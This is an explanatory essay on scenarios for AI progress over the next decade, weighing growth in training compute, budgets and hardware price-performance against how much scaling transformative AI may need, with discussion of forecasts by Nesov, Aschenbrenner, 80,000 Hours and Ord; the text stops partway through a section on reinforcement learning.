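# Scenarios for AI Progress Over the Next Decade: Near Transformation, Self-Funding Growth, or a Wait for Hardware

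## Three scenarios for AI over the next decade

Frontier AI models, the most capable systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build, have improved largely because developers trained each generation with far more computing power than the last. Chips got better and cheaper, but most of the increase in computing power came from bigger budgets. Budgets cannot keep multiplying unless AI generates enough revenue to fund them, so progress over the next decade depends a good deal on what the models can do, and how much revenue they generate, before spending reaches its ceiling.

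The milestone in these scenarios is transformative AI, which would change the economy or science on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by doing most cognitive work. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The two ideas overlap heavily, but a system could transform the economy and still fail at some tasks that people find easy.

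### Compute and its price

Training a model means showing a neural network enormous amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

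An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Forecasters count in orders of magnitude because each tenfold increase in compute has tended to bring a roughly similar step in ability. If compute grows fivefold a year, it gains about 0.7 orders of magnitude annually and seven in a decade, a ten-millionfold increase.

Compute also goes further as methods and data improve. If a new technique reaches the same ability with a third of the operations, the effect is the same as tripling a developer's chips. A post in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, multiplies fourfold yearly growth in training compute by a threefold yearly gain in efficiency to get twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute. The efficiency figure is the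 less certain of the two. The Epoch AI post gives a personal best guess of a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. With the same growth in training compute, that interval implies that effective compute grows between 8-fold and 200-fold a year.

Hardware price-performance is the computing power that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys in a complete data centre. Epoch AI finds that the figure for chips alone has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023 (90 per cent interval of 36 to 66), doubling every 1.7 years. Nesov's estimate, which also includes networking, buildings and power supply, is roughly 40 per cent a year.

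Measured in orders of magnitude, higher spending supplied about three quarters of the growth in compute. Epoch's dashboard shows the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips, that gives 5.2, close to the observed growth in compute. The fit is looser than it looks, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, and because an older Epoch AI estimate over a longer period shows costs rising only 2.4-fold a year. Even that is much faster than the improvement in chips. Spending by a single company can rise faster still. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

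Growth of this kind is soon limited by the size of the economy. Capital expenditure on AI, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is almost 1 per cent of world output. If it doubled every year, it would exceed today's world output in seven years. Either spending growth slows or AI makes the economy grow much faster. Nesov calculates that if budgets stopped rising, the computing power of the largest training systems would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Progress would continue because, as Epoch points out, level spending still adds to the stock of chips for years, the chips keep improving, and researchers can go on training new models with the compute they have.

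### Two questions and three scenarios

The three scenarios differ in how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate today's models from transformative AI, and in whether the revenue from each generation of models is enough to fund the next.

In the near-threshold scenario, transformative AI is close enough for the industry to reach with money that investors and large firms can already raise. Revenue then matters rather little, because a developer could lose money until it got there. If transformative AI needed a hundred times the effective compute of today's best models, and effective compute grew twelvefold a year, the industry would reach it in a little under two years.

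Now suppose it needed eight orders of magnitude. The same pace would have to hold for more than seven years, and the cost of a training run would rise more than a thousandfold. Nobody lends that much without evidence of likely returns. In the self-funding scenario, better models bring in more revenue, which pays for a larger training run directly or by supporting borrowing, and the cycle repeats until the models cross the threshold. But if chip factories or power plants cannot keep up with orders, compute grows only as fast as new capacity can be built, even when demand is higher.

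In the waiting-for-hardware scenario, the threshold is just as distant, but revenue falls short. Budgets level off, and compute then grows only as fast as hardware improves. At 1.4-fold yearly growth, a tenfold increase in compute takes nearly seven years, compared with about seventeen months at fivefold growth.

One scenario can give way to another. Revenue might pay for two more generations of models and then stall, and the industry would then wait through the early 2030s until cheaper hardware and better algorithms brought the threshold within an ordinary budget. *Plateau*, one of the storylines in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, describes a short pause of this kind. A recession and a shortage of good training data dry up funding, a last giant training run disappoints in mid-2027, and start-ups fold while the largest firms survive. Investors return during 2028, but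 they fund practical products, which does not by itself restart the growth of training budgets.

A company can also fail while the industry keeps scaling, because other developers can use its data centres. Epoch reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its rival xAI had built in Memphis, and part of its successor. Colossus 1 has computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. xAI had not failed, but a bankruptcy court would probably also transfer a failed company's machines to a developer that needed more chips to serve its customers. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so the collapse of either would leave most of the hardware running elsewhere. The danger for other companies is that one failure could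 frighten lenders away from the whole sector. The sign of the waiting-for-hardware scenario is therefore a levelling of total spending, and a headline bankruptcy is weak evidence for it.

### Two arguments from 2024

*The limits of dollar scaling, and four scenarios for near-future AI*, a February 2024 post on the blog Educating Silicon, set out the reasoning behind these scenarios before the present boom in AI revenue. The cost of training a frontier model was rising tenfold every two years. Starting from $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, that trend leads to $1 trillion for a single model by 2031 and to more than the world's economic output soon after. Large technology companies had annual incomes of $30 billion to $100 billion, and the post predicted that shareholders would rebel well before investment came near such sums. Governments racing one another might add one or two orders of magnitude;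 for comparison, the Apollo programme cost about $280 billion in today's money. After that, the post argued, AI would either have made a large leap in ability or would stall, possibly for decades, until Moore's law (the long-run improvement of computer chips) caught up or someone found a much better algorithm.

The post gave four possibilities for how far AI would get before the money ran out, which would probably happen within ten to fifteen years.

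| Scenario | Probability | Where progress stops | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Damp Squib | 10% | At about the level of GPT-4 | No company earns more than $1 billion from AI once the hype passes; investment collapses |
| The Typical Cycle | 40% | A little beyond GPT-4 | A change about as large as the internet or the smartphone, with full automation of a handful of job categories |
| The Jetsons Pause | 40% | Just short of human level | A change on the scale of the industrial revolution, slowed by social friction; the best research still needs people |
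| The Future is Now | 10% | No stop before superhuman ability | AI advances science and AI itself, with chip factories and power plants limiting the pace |

Events have ruled out the Damp Squib scenario. Anthropic's revenue run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, reached $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch, and 80,000 Hours puts the figure for all frontier AI at around $100 billion. Anthropic alone would have to lose about 97 per cent of its sales for a crash to meet the post's test. The technology has also advanced beyond the level of GPT-4.

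The Typical Cycle's technical premise, that progress would stall slightly beyond the models of early 2024, no longer fits the evidence. GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. 80,000 Hours reports that by September 2026 the best models succeeded half the time at tasks that take more than 16 hours, and in October AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, many of which had stood for decades. The scenario's economic premise could still hold. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models, including the two strongest on its capabilities index, on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. If progress stopped today, the resulting change might be as large as the internet's, but no larger.

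The Jetsons Pause and the Future is Now both remain possible, although the Jetsons Pause needs revising. In the post, AI masters tasks in a single order, starting with routine office work and ending with original research. In mathematics, the order has been reversed. Models prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove, but they still cannot do much ordinary office work unsupervised.

By the industrial-revolution standard, the Jetsons Pause already counts as transformative AI, so the post in effect gave even odds to crossing that threshold before the money ran out. It left little room for a self-funding scenario because it treated the affordable budget as a limit set by existing profits and governments, when AI's own revenue might raise that limit. The expected shareholder revolt has not happened. Epoch notes that capital expenditure now consumes most of the operating profits of the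 cloud companies leading the construction, and they are still increasing it.

Four months after the blog post, Leopold Aschenbrenner drew a far more urgent conclusion from much the same premise. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Axios's summary of his 165-page essay. The essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, is best known for the claim that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. An addendum titled "It's this decade or bust" contains his argument about the whole decade.

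Aschenbrenner writes that he used to doubt short timelines because it seemed arbitrary to single out one decade when nobody knew what AGI would take. He now argues that people should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI needs, and that the number gained per decade varies. Moore's law at its fastest produced 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade. He expected about 5 in the four years after GPT-4 and more than 10 over the 2020s.

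For example, a forecaster might think the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next fifteen orders of magnitude, and expect the world to cover ten of them in the first decade and two in each decade after that. That forecaster would put a two-thirds probability on reaching the threshold in the first decade and spread the remaining third over the following twenty-five years.

Aschenbrenner argues that the rush will end because each of its sources can deliver its largest gains only once. Spending on a single training cluster could rise from millions of dollars to $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade, but after that it can grow only about as fast as the economy, around 2 per cent a year. Chip designers gained a great deal by specialising processors for AI and using less precise number formats, but the scope for further specialisation is limited. Algorithmic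 research speeds up as money and talent flow in, then slows once most of the available talent already works on it. He considers this last point the most uncertain. He calls the period after the early 2030s a "slow slog".

The argument shows that the chance of reaching the threshold in any one year should be much higher during the rush than after it. It cannot show that the threshold lies within the rush, because that depends on the range the forecaster starts from. If the forecaster spreads the probability evenly over forty orders of magnitude, only a quarter of it falls in the first decade. The argument also assumes that effective compute is the input that matters. Some of what AI needs, such as years of data from real workplaces, may take calendar time however many chips there are. 80,000 Hours lists this possibility among the reasons for slower progress.

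Aschenbrenner's essay differs from the blog post mainly in its estimates. He put the ceiling on spending much higher and thought the threshold was much closer. Both writers expected a long period of slow progress if the rush fell short.

### Fast, medium and long futures

80,000 Hours first published its article in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026, after AI revenue had grown large enough to change the argument. The article describes two races. In the first, revenue from AI models must grow enough to fund the next round of training before companies can no longer afford it. In the second, models must become useful enough at AI research to take over from human researchers before companies run out of people to hire. 80,000 Hours expects both races to be decided between about 2028 and 2032, and the article outlines three scenarios.

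In the fast scenario, transformative AI arrives within a few years, perhaps as soon as 2027. Extending the trend in revenue leads roughly to this outcome, if deployment obstacles and data shortages are mild and AI speeds up AI research at least somewhat. In the medium scenario, transformative AI has not arrived by 2029 and progress begins to slow, but the models are already close. AI that can take over the coding in AI research arrives in the early 2030s. Systems that outperform human experts may follow a year later, or they may take another three to ten years. In the long scenario, AI becomes much better at clearly defined tasks but never masters the ill-defined, lengthy work that makes up a large part of most professional jobs. The economy cannot supply enough compute to overcome this soon, and the world looks fairly normal for decades apart from a good deal of automation.

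The fast future resembles the near-threshold scenario and has matching dates, but the argument for it fits that scenario less well. 80,000 Hours points out that frontier AI revenue has grown more than threefold a year and would reach $10 trillion around 2030 if that growth continued, at which point the systems earning it would probably be close to AGI. An industry whose sales grow a hundredfold on the way to the threshold is funding itself. The fast future therefore includes two different stories with similar timelines. In one, the threshold is so near that revenue hardly matters. In the other, it is several orders of magnitude away, but revenue grows fast enough to close the gap by 2030. A fall in AI revenue in 2027 could prevent the second but would make little difference to the first.

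The medium future has no single counterpart among the three scenarios, because 80,000 Hours defines it by when growth slows without specifying why. Growth could slow because revenue disappoints, or while revenue is still rising fast, since 80,000 Hours considers chip supply a bigger problem than funding after 2028. In the second case, the self-funding scenario continues, but only as fast as factories can be built.

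The long future is the scenario closest to a wait for hardware, and 80,000 Hours gives it a plausible financial mechanism. Once AI has automated the tasks with checkable answers, revenue stops growing, freely available models catch up and reduce profit margins, and investment in the next generation becomes hard to justify. But the original obstacle is a gap in what current training can teach. Reinforcement learning, the method behind most recent gains, rewards a model for correct answers, and much professional work has no answer that anyone can check quickly. More compute may narrow that gap, and 80,000 Hours sees signs that it already does. If it does not, the wait would be for a new training method, which could arrive well before or well after cheaper hardware makes up the difference.

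## How fast compute grows with rising budgets and without them

Nesov estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year if budgets stayed flat. The estimate comes from a short calculation that compares the largest training systems of 2022, 2024 and 2026. A training system includes the chips used to train a frontier model, the network that links them, the buildings and the power supply.

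### How much of the growth came from money

| Year | System | Operations per second | Cost to build | Cost per 10¹⁵ operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | $45,000 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas) | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | $22,000 |

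The last row was a forecast, since Nesov wrote in 2025. Computing speed rises about 160-fold in four years from the first system to the last, or 3.55-fold a year.

Nesov gave costs for only the last two systems. The cost of building a system rose from about $4.5 billion to about $25 billion in two years, or 2.35-fold a year. Over the same period, the price of a given amount of computing power halved, so hardware price-performance improved about 1.42-fold a year.

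Multiplying 2.35 by 1.42 gives 3.34, somewhat less than 3.55, because the two factors cover only 2024 to 2026, while 3.55 is the average for 2022 to 2026. Computing speed grew about 14-fold from 2022 to 2024, or 3.7-fold a year, and about 11-fold from 2024 to 2026, or 3.3-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, higher spending accounted for about 71 per cent of the growth after 2024 and better hardware for the rest.

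Other measurements give a similar split between spending and hardware improvements. In an earlier study of leading AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that performance doubled every nine months and purchase cost every thirteen, so higher spending accounted for 69 per cent of the growth. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the computing power OpenAI uses across its whole fleet of chips quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's compute spending grew threefold a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.33 a year for cheaper hardware.

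Nesov's 3.55 is lower than the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports, probably in part because Nesov assumes that every training run lasts three and a half months. Epoch attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs. Runs cannot lengthen indefinitely while the field moves fast, because a developer that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one that is still training. Epoch warns that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up for it with more chips.

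The other reason is the shift to less precise number formats. Aschenbrenner listed this shift among the one-time gains, and there is little room left to reduce precision below four bits. Nesov counted only 16-bit arithmetic, and later estimated that including the move to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers would double the growth over two years from 12-fold to 24-fold, or nearly fivefold a year.

### Holding the budget flat

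If the cost of the largest system kept rising 2.35-fold a year, it would grow from $25 billion in 2026 to about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was borderline plausible and the 2030 figure probably could not happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. At $770 billion, one system would cost more than three quarters of what the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year.

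The $140 billion system would be about 2,000 times as fast as the one that trained GPT-4. It could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Nesov then supposed that budgets stopped rising in 2028 and worked out how long the next 2,000-fold increase would take. The number of years is the logarithm of the increase divided by the logarithm of yearly growth:

- With rising budgets: log 2,000 ÷ log 3.55 = 3.301 ÷ 0.550 = 6.0 years
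- With a flat budget: log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 = 3.301 ÷ 0.146 = 22.6 years

Nesov rounds the second result to 22 years, which leads to 2050.

A modest disagreement about how much money the industry can raise leads to a large disagreement about dates. If investors refused to go beyond $60 billion instead of $140 billion, the slow period would start about a year earlier, with a system 3.55 times less powerful. Growth from there would still be 1.4-fold a year, so making up the lost year would take nearly four years.

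A developer with a fixed budget could also lengthen each training run. Nesov expects this to happen once hardware and methods change more slowly, because developers will then gain less by waiting. Extending a run from three and a half months to seven doubles the training compute, about as much as two years of hardware improvement would. But a developer can double the length only once or twice before a single run takes more than a year.

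### Objections to the 22 years

One commenter on Nesov's post estimated growth in training compute from chip supply rather than from budgets and price-performance. The commenter multiplied computing power per square millimetre of chip, the area of AI chips produced each year, and the share of those chips that goes into one training run. For the three years after 2025, the commenter expected these to grow 1.35-fold, 1.65-fold and 1.5-fold a year, so the compute in one training run would grow about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's trend.

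The first two factors imply that world output of AI computing power grows about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI has measured annual growth of 2.5-fold since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The share of chips used in one run cannot keep growing, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. For the long period after the boom, the commenter expected output to grow 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold.

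Nesov accepted that assuming a flat budget was too strict and used the dot-com bubble to estimate how much budgets might grow. The largest telecoms projects around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI spending followed the same path after a crash, a leading company in 2050 could invest $420 billion a year, three times the $140 billion cost of the 2028 training system. Two years of investment could go into one system, which would cost $840 billion, six times as much as the 2028 system. A sixfold budget is worth about five years of hardware improvement, so the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete in about 2045.

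That averages out to budget growth of about 1.1-fold a year over the whole period. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 1.54, close to the commenter's 1.56. I would not read much into the match, because both sides chose their long-run rates by judgement. The commenter conceded that output might well grow only 1.2-fold a year, which would lower the total to 1.44 and delay the date to about 2049. Nesov also expected uneven growth, with a collapse in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower level.

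Competition or a slump could also lower costs by reducing Nvidia's profit, which makes up much of the price of a training system. Nesov put the full cost of the 2024 system at about $49,000 per chip and calculated that, even if 90 per cent of the server price were profit, removing all of it would cut the total by about 62 per cent. The same budget would then buy 2.6 times as much computing power, saving 2.8 years out of 22.5. A later reply in the same discussion put Nvidia's margin at only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, which would reduce the saving to less than one year.

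This saving also happens only once, and if it came before 2029 it would add to the boom and leave less for the years after it. Google already has much of it, because it designs its own chips. Epoch AI finds that Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, counting what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Nvidia's customers don't have the saving yet. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* gives a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter to October 2026, so production costs were only about a quarter of revenue.

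The most serious objection is that the 1.4 might not hold if budgets stay flat. Chip companies pay for research out of chip sales. Another commenter argued that sustaining the pace of improvement probably requires exponentially growing research spending, so if sales levelled off, efficiency gains might fall to almost nothing. Nesov replied that 1.4 was only a starting point, a long-lived trend to adjust from, and that research funded by the enormous sales of the 2020s might still be improving chips in the 2030s because semiconductor research takes so long to reach the market.

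Level sales would still pay for a great deal of research. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, up 110 per cent in a year, and a plateau at that level would bring in more than $400 billion annually. Hardware progress therefore seems more likely to slow gradually than to stop suddenly. But unlike the other two objections, this one implies a longer wait, and its effect could be larger than theirs. If hardware improved only 1.2-fold a year, roughly half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the wait would almost double.

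| Yearly growth in compute | Assumption | Years for a 2,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55 | Budgets keep rising as in 2022–2026 | 6 |
| 1.66 | Flat budget, top of the measured range for chips since 2023 | 15 |
| 1.55 | Budget grows 1.1-fold a year, hardware 1.4-fold | 17 |
| 1.49 | Flat budget, central estimate for chips since 2023 | 19 |
| 1.40 | Flat budget, Nesov's original assumption | 23 |
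| 1.36 | Flat budget, bottom of the measured range for chips | 25 |
| 1.20 | Flat budget, hardware progress slows by about half | 42 |

### What a dollar of hardware buys

The measured range in the table comes from Epoch AI, which divided the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. Price-performance rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced its older H100s. Three years of data with one large jump are weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison agrees with the range. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an increase of about 49 per cent a year.

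The rest of a data centre may improve more slowly than its chips. Epoch also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which is less than an outside customer would pay. But peak arithmetic speed can understate how much more useful a new system is. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

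Epoch's price series stops at the end of 2025, just as rents began to climb. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a developer signing in March got 28 per cent less computing for the same money. Before that, rents had been falling for more than two years. SemiAnalysis' composite index of H100 rents fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025.

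Prices were still high in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, well above the $2.74 transaction price. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21 per cent on 1 October, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026).

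Renters do not seem to save much by switching to newer chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for the B200, a Blackwell chip, in late November. On Nesov's figures, a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so this is about $3.80 an hour per H100 equivalent. The two rental prices come from different measures taken six weeks apart, and the B200 has other advantages, such as more memory. Still, scarcity appears to have offset much of the saving from better chip design.

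Other parts of a data centre have become more expensive too. SemiAnalysis lists memory, fibre-optic cable and gas turbines among the products whose prices have jumped. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the financial year starting in early 2027.

While the shortage lasts, more of the growth in compute has to come from higher spending. If budgets stopped growing, the shortage would probably end, because demand from fast-growing AI companies pushed prices up. Rents and margins would fall, and compute per dollar would jump once, then grow at whatever pace engineers could sustain. Prices in 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how fast hardware would improve after a slowdown.

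### The forecasts against the machines of 2026

Nesov's forecast of computing power for 2026, 1.1 × 10²¹ operations a second, was close. Epoch AI projected that the Abilene data centre would match 1.0 million H100 chips in November 2026, which is about 10²¹ operations a second. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI now lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

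Nesov's estimate of $22,000 per H100-equivalent for Abilene looks too low. Epoch AI put the capital cost of New Carlisle, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each, more than twice as much. The comparison is loose because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, but the later reply about Nvidia's margin also put the full cost of a gigawatt of Nvidia hardware at about $50 billion. At that rate, Abilene, which needs about 0.9 gigawatts, would cost $45 billion, and the next step on the trend would cost about $250 billion in 2028. The industry would then reach any given spending limit sooner than Nesov first calculated. The effect on price-performance is harder to judge, because Nesov's 2024 figure allowed only about $5,000 per chip for land, buildings and power and may also be too low.

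Construction plans suggest that the largest sites will grow more slowly after 2026. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times as many as Colossus 2 has now, or growth of 2.2-fold a year. Nesov's original trend requires about 15 million during 2028. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a site that large would already have to be under construction to open by the end of 2028. Developers could still combine several sites for one training run if the connections between them were fast enough.

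Nesov has revised the forecast more than once. In September 2025, OpenAI's plans came to about 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years, spread across several locations. Nesov took this as evidence that nobody was preparing the single 5-gigawatt training system that the trend required for 2028, and lowered the estimate to about 2 gigawatts. A few months later, Nesov expected the industry to take until about 2030 to reach the level first forecast for 2028, and budgets to mostly level off around then.

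By mid-2026 Nesov thought a leading AI company might have 10 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2027, and the estimates rose again. In this version the largest training run uses about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. The 2028 figure is less than half of the original 5 × 10²⁸, even though it counts faster 8-bit arithmetic. After 2028 compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, well below the pace of the boom but well above 1.4-fold. Budgets keep rising into the 2030s, so the slowdown is gradual rather than the abrupt stop of the original calculation.

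Publicly known training runs are much smaller than 2026 hardware would allow. In mid-2026, the largest run Epoch AI listed was xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had calculated that a 2026 system could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much. The gap is probably due partly to secrecy, since leading developers rarely publish their training compute, and partly to delay, since Abilene was not due to reach full size until November.

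Developers have also chosen to use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, they run many experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to an expensive run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and that about half of its total compute in 2025 went to serving customers.

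A developer whose budget stopped growing would therefore still have some room to enlarge its training runs. Even on Nesov's higher estimate for 2026, the largest run used only about a third of the compute Abilene could deliver in three and a half months. Using all of it would triple training compute without any new chips, a larger gain than three years of hardware improvement at 1.4-fold a year. But the developer could then run fewer experiments, which would probably slow progress in algorithms.

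## How much more scaling transformative AI might need

The benefit of another tenfold increase in compute depends on how a developer uses it. The extra compute can go into pretraining, where a model learns from a huge body of text, into reinforcement learning afterwards, or into letting the finished model reason for longer each time someone uses it.

### What a factor of ten buys

During pretraining a model learns to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one. Its error, called the loss, is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that loss falls as a power of training compute:

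L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11 per cent. Text is never perfectly predictable, so later versions of the formula add a minimum loss that no amount of compute can reduce.

The loss is an average over all tokens, so an 11 per cent drop does not correspond to a fixed gain in what a model can do. Most tokens are easy to predict, while a proof or a program may depend on a few that are hard. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an agent that needs 20 steps to book a hotel. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time, so a gradual fall in error can look to a user like a sudden jump from useless to useful.

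Loss can also fall without much practical benefit. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that returns to pretraining continue because the world contains a vast number of rare things, some appearing only once in a hundred billion tokens. Learning them lowers a model's loss but may not make it any better at running a project.

Models' average performance across many tests has still risen fairly steadily with compute. 80,000 Hours cites BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of questions chosen to be difficult for language models, where scores rose steadily as training compute grew a thousandfold. An early OpenAI coding model solved progressively harder problems as its compute grew 100,000-fold.

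Reinforcement learning added a separate source of gains from 2024, by making models more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that had led to correct answers. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer correctly. OpenAI's o1, which was GPT-4o with reinforcement learning added, scored 70 per cent, about the same as the experts. The extra training was cheap at first, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about $1 million on computing power for this stage of its R1 model.

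This kind of training also made longer reasoning worthwhile. Earlier models drifted off topic or compounded their mistakes after the equivalent of about a minute's thought, while o1 could reason usefully for about an hour. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it reasoned for up to 100 times longer than normal.

Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so developers could multiply that amount many times over without raising their total spending much. According to 80,000 Hours, it now uses most training compute, so it can grow only about as fast as the total.

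### Ord's argument about costlier use

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, predicted this limit in October 2025. He argued that most of the gains from reasoning models had come from longer reasoning when the models are used, and that reinforcement learning itself scaled poorly.

Ord compared two charts OpenAI published with o1. Raising the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 20 to 80 per cent took about 100 times as much reasoning, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Other estimates suggested that 100 times as much pretraining was worth roughly 1,000 times as much reasoning. On these figures, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining, would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

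Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total training cost while it used only a small share of the compute. Raising it from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute increases the total by only about 9 per cent. Once it equals pretraining compute, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought one more cheap jump might remain. After that, developers would have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

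Nesov objected that the scaling laws for pretraining still held. Ord replied that they might well hold, but that they relate compute to loss, and he was talking about how fast developers enlarged their training runs and what they got in return. He thought both had declined since GPT-4, and estimated that yearly growth in pretraining compute had fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He agreed that the largest models being too expensive to serve to customers helped explain the stall. If so, the stall could end when better hardware makes large models cheaper to run, and there is some sign that it has ended. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's Mythos model was significantly ahead of trend on a composite of benchmarks, and that the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run.

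The compute needed for long reasoning also falls, because the algorithmic gains that make training more efficient usually make models more efficient to run too, according to 80,000 Hours. A developer can also have a model reason at length, then train the next one to give nearly the same answers immediately. DeepMind used essentially this cycle to make AlphaZero superhuman at Go.

Progress did not slow in the year after Ord wrote, which counts against his expectation. But some of the best results were very expensive. In 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million reward. OpenAI said its models wrote more than 100 billion tokens on the way to the solution. A person thinking at 300 tokens a minute would need over 600 years without a break to get through that many. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026)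 reports that some top AI researchers now run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Ord seems to have been right about where much of the money would go but too pessimistic about how much progress it would buy.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

A second doubt from 2025 was that reinforcement learning might only make a model reliable at things the base model, produced by pretraining alone, could already do occasionally. If so, pretraining would limit what the model could do after reinforcement learning.

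Researchers tested this with a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem at k if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 98 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 400. If training raises its success rate from 1 to 60 per cent, the model becomes far more useful, but the base model could already find the answer.

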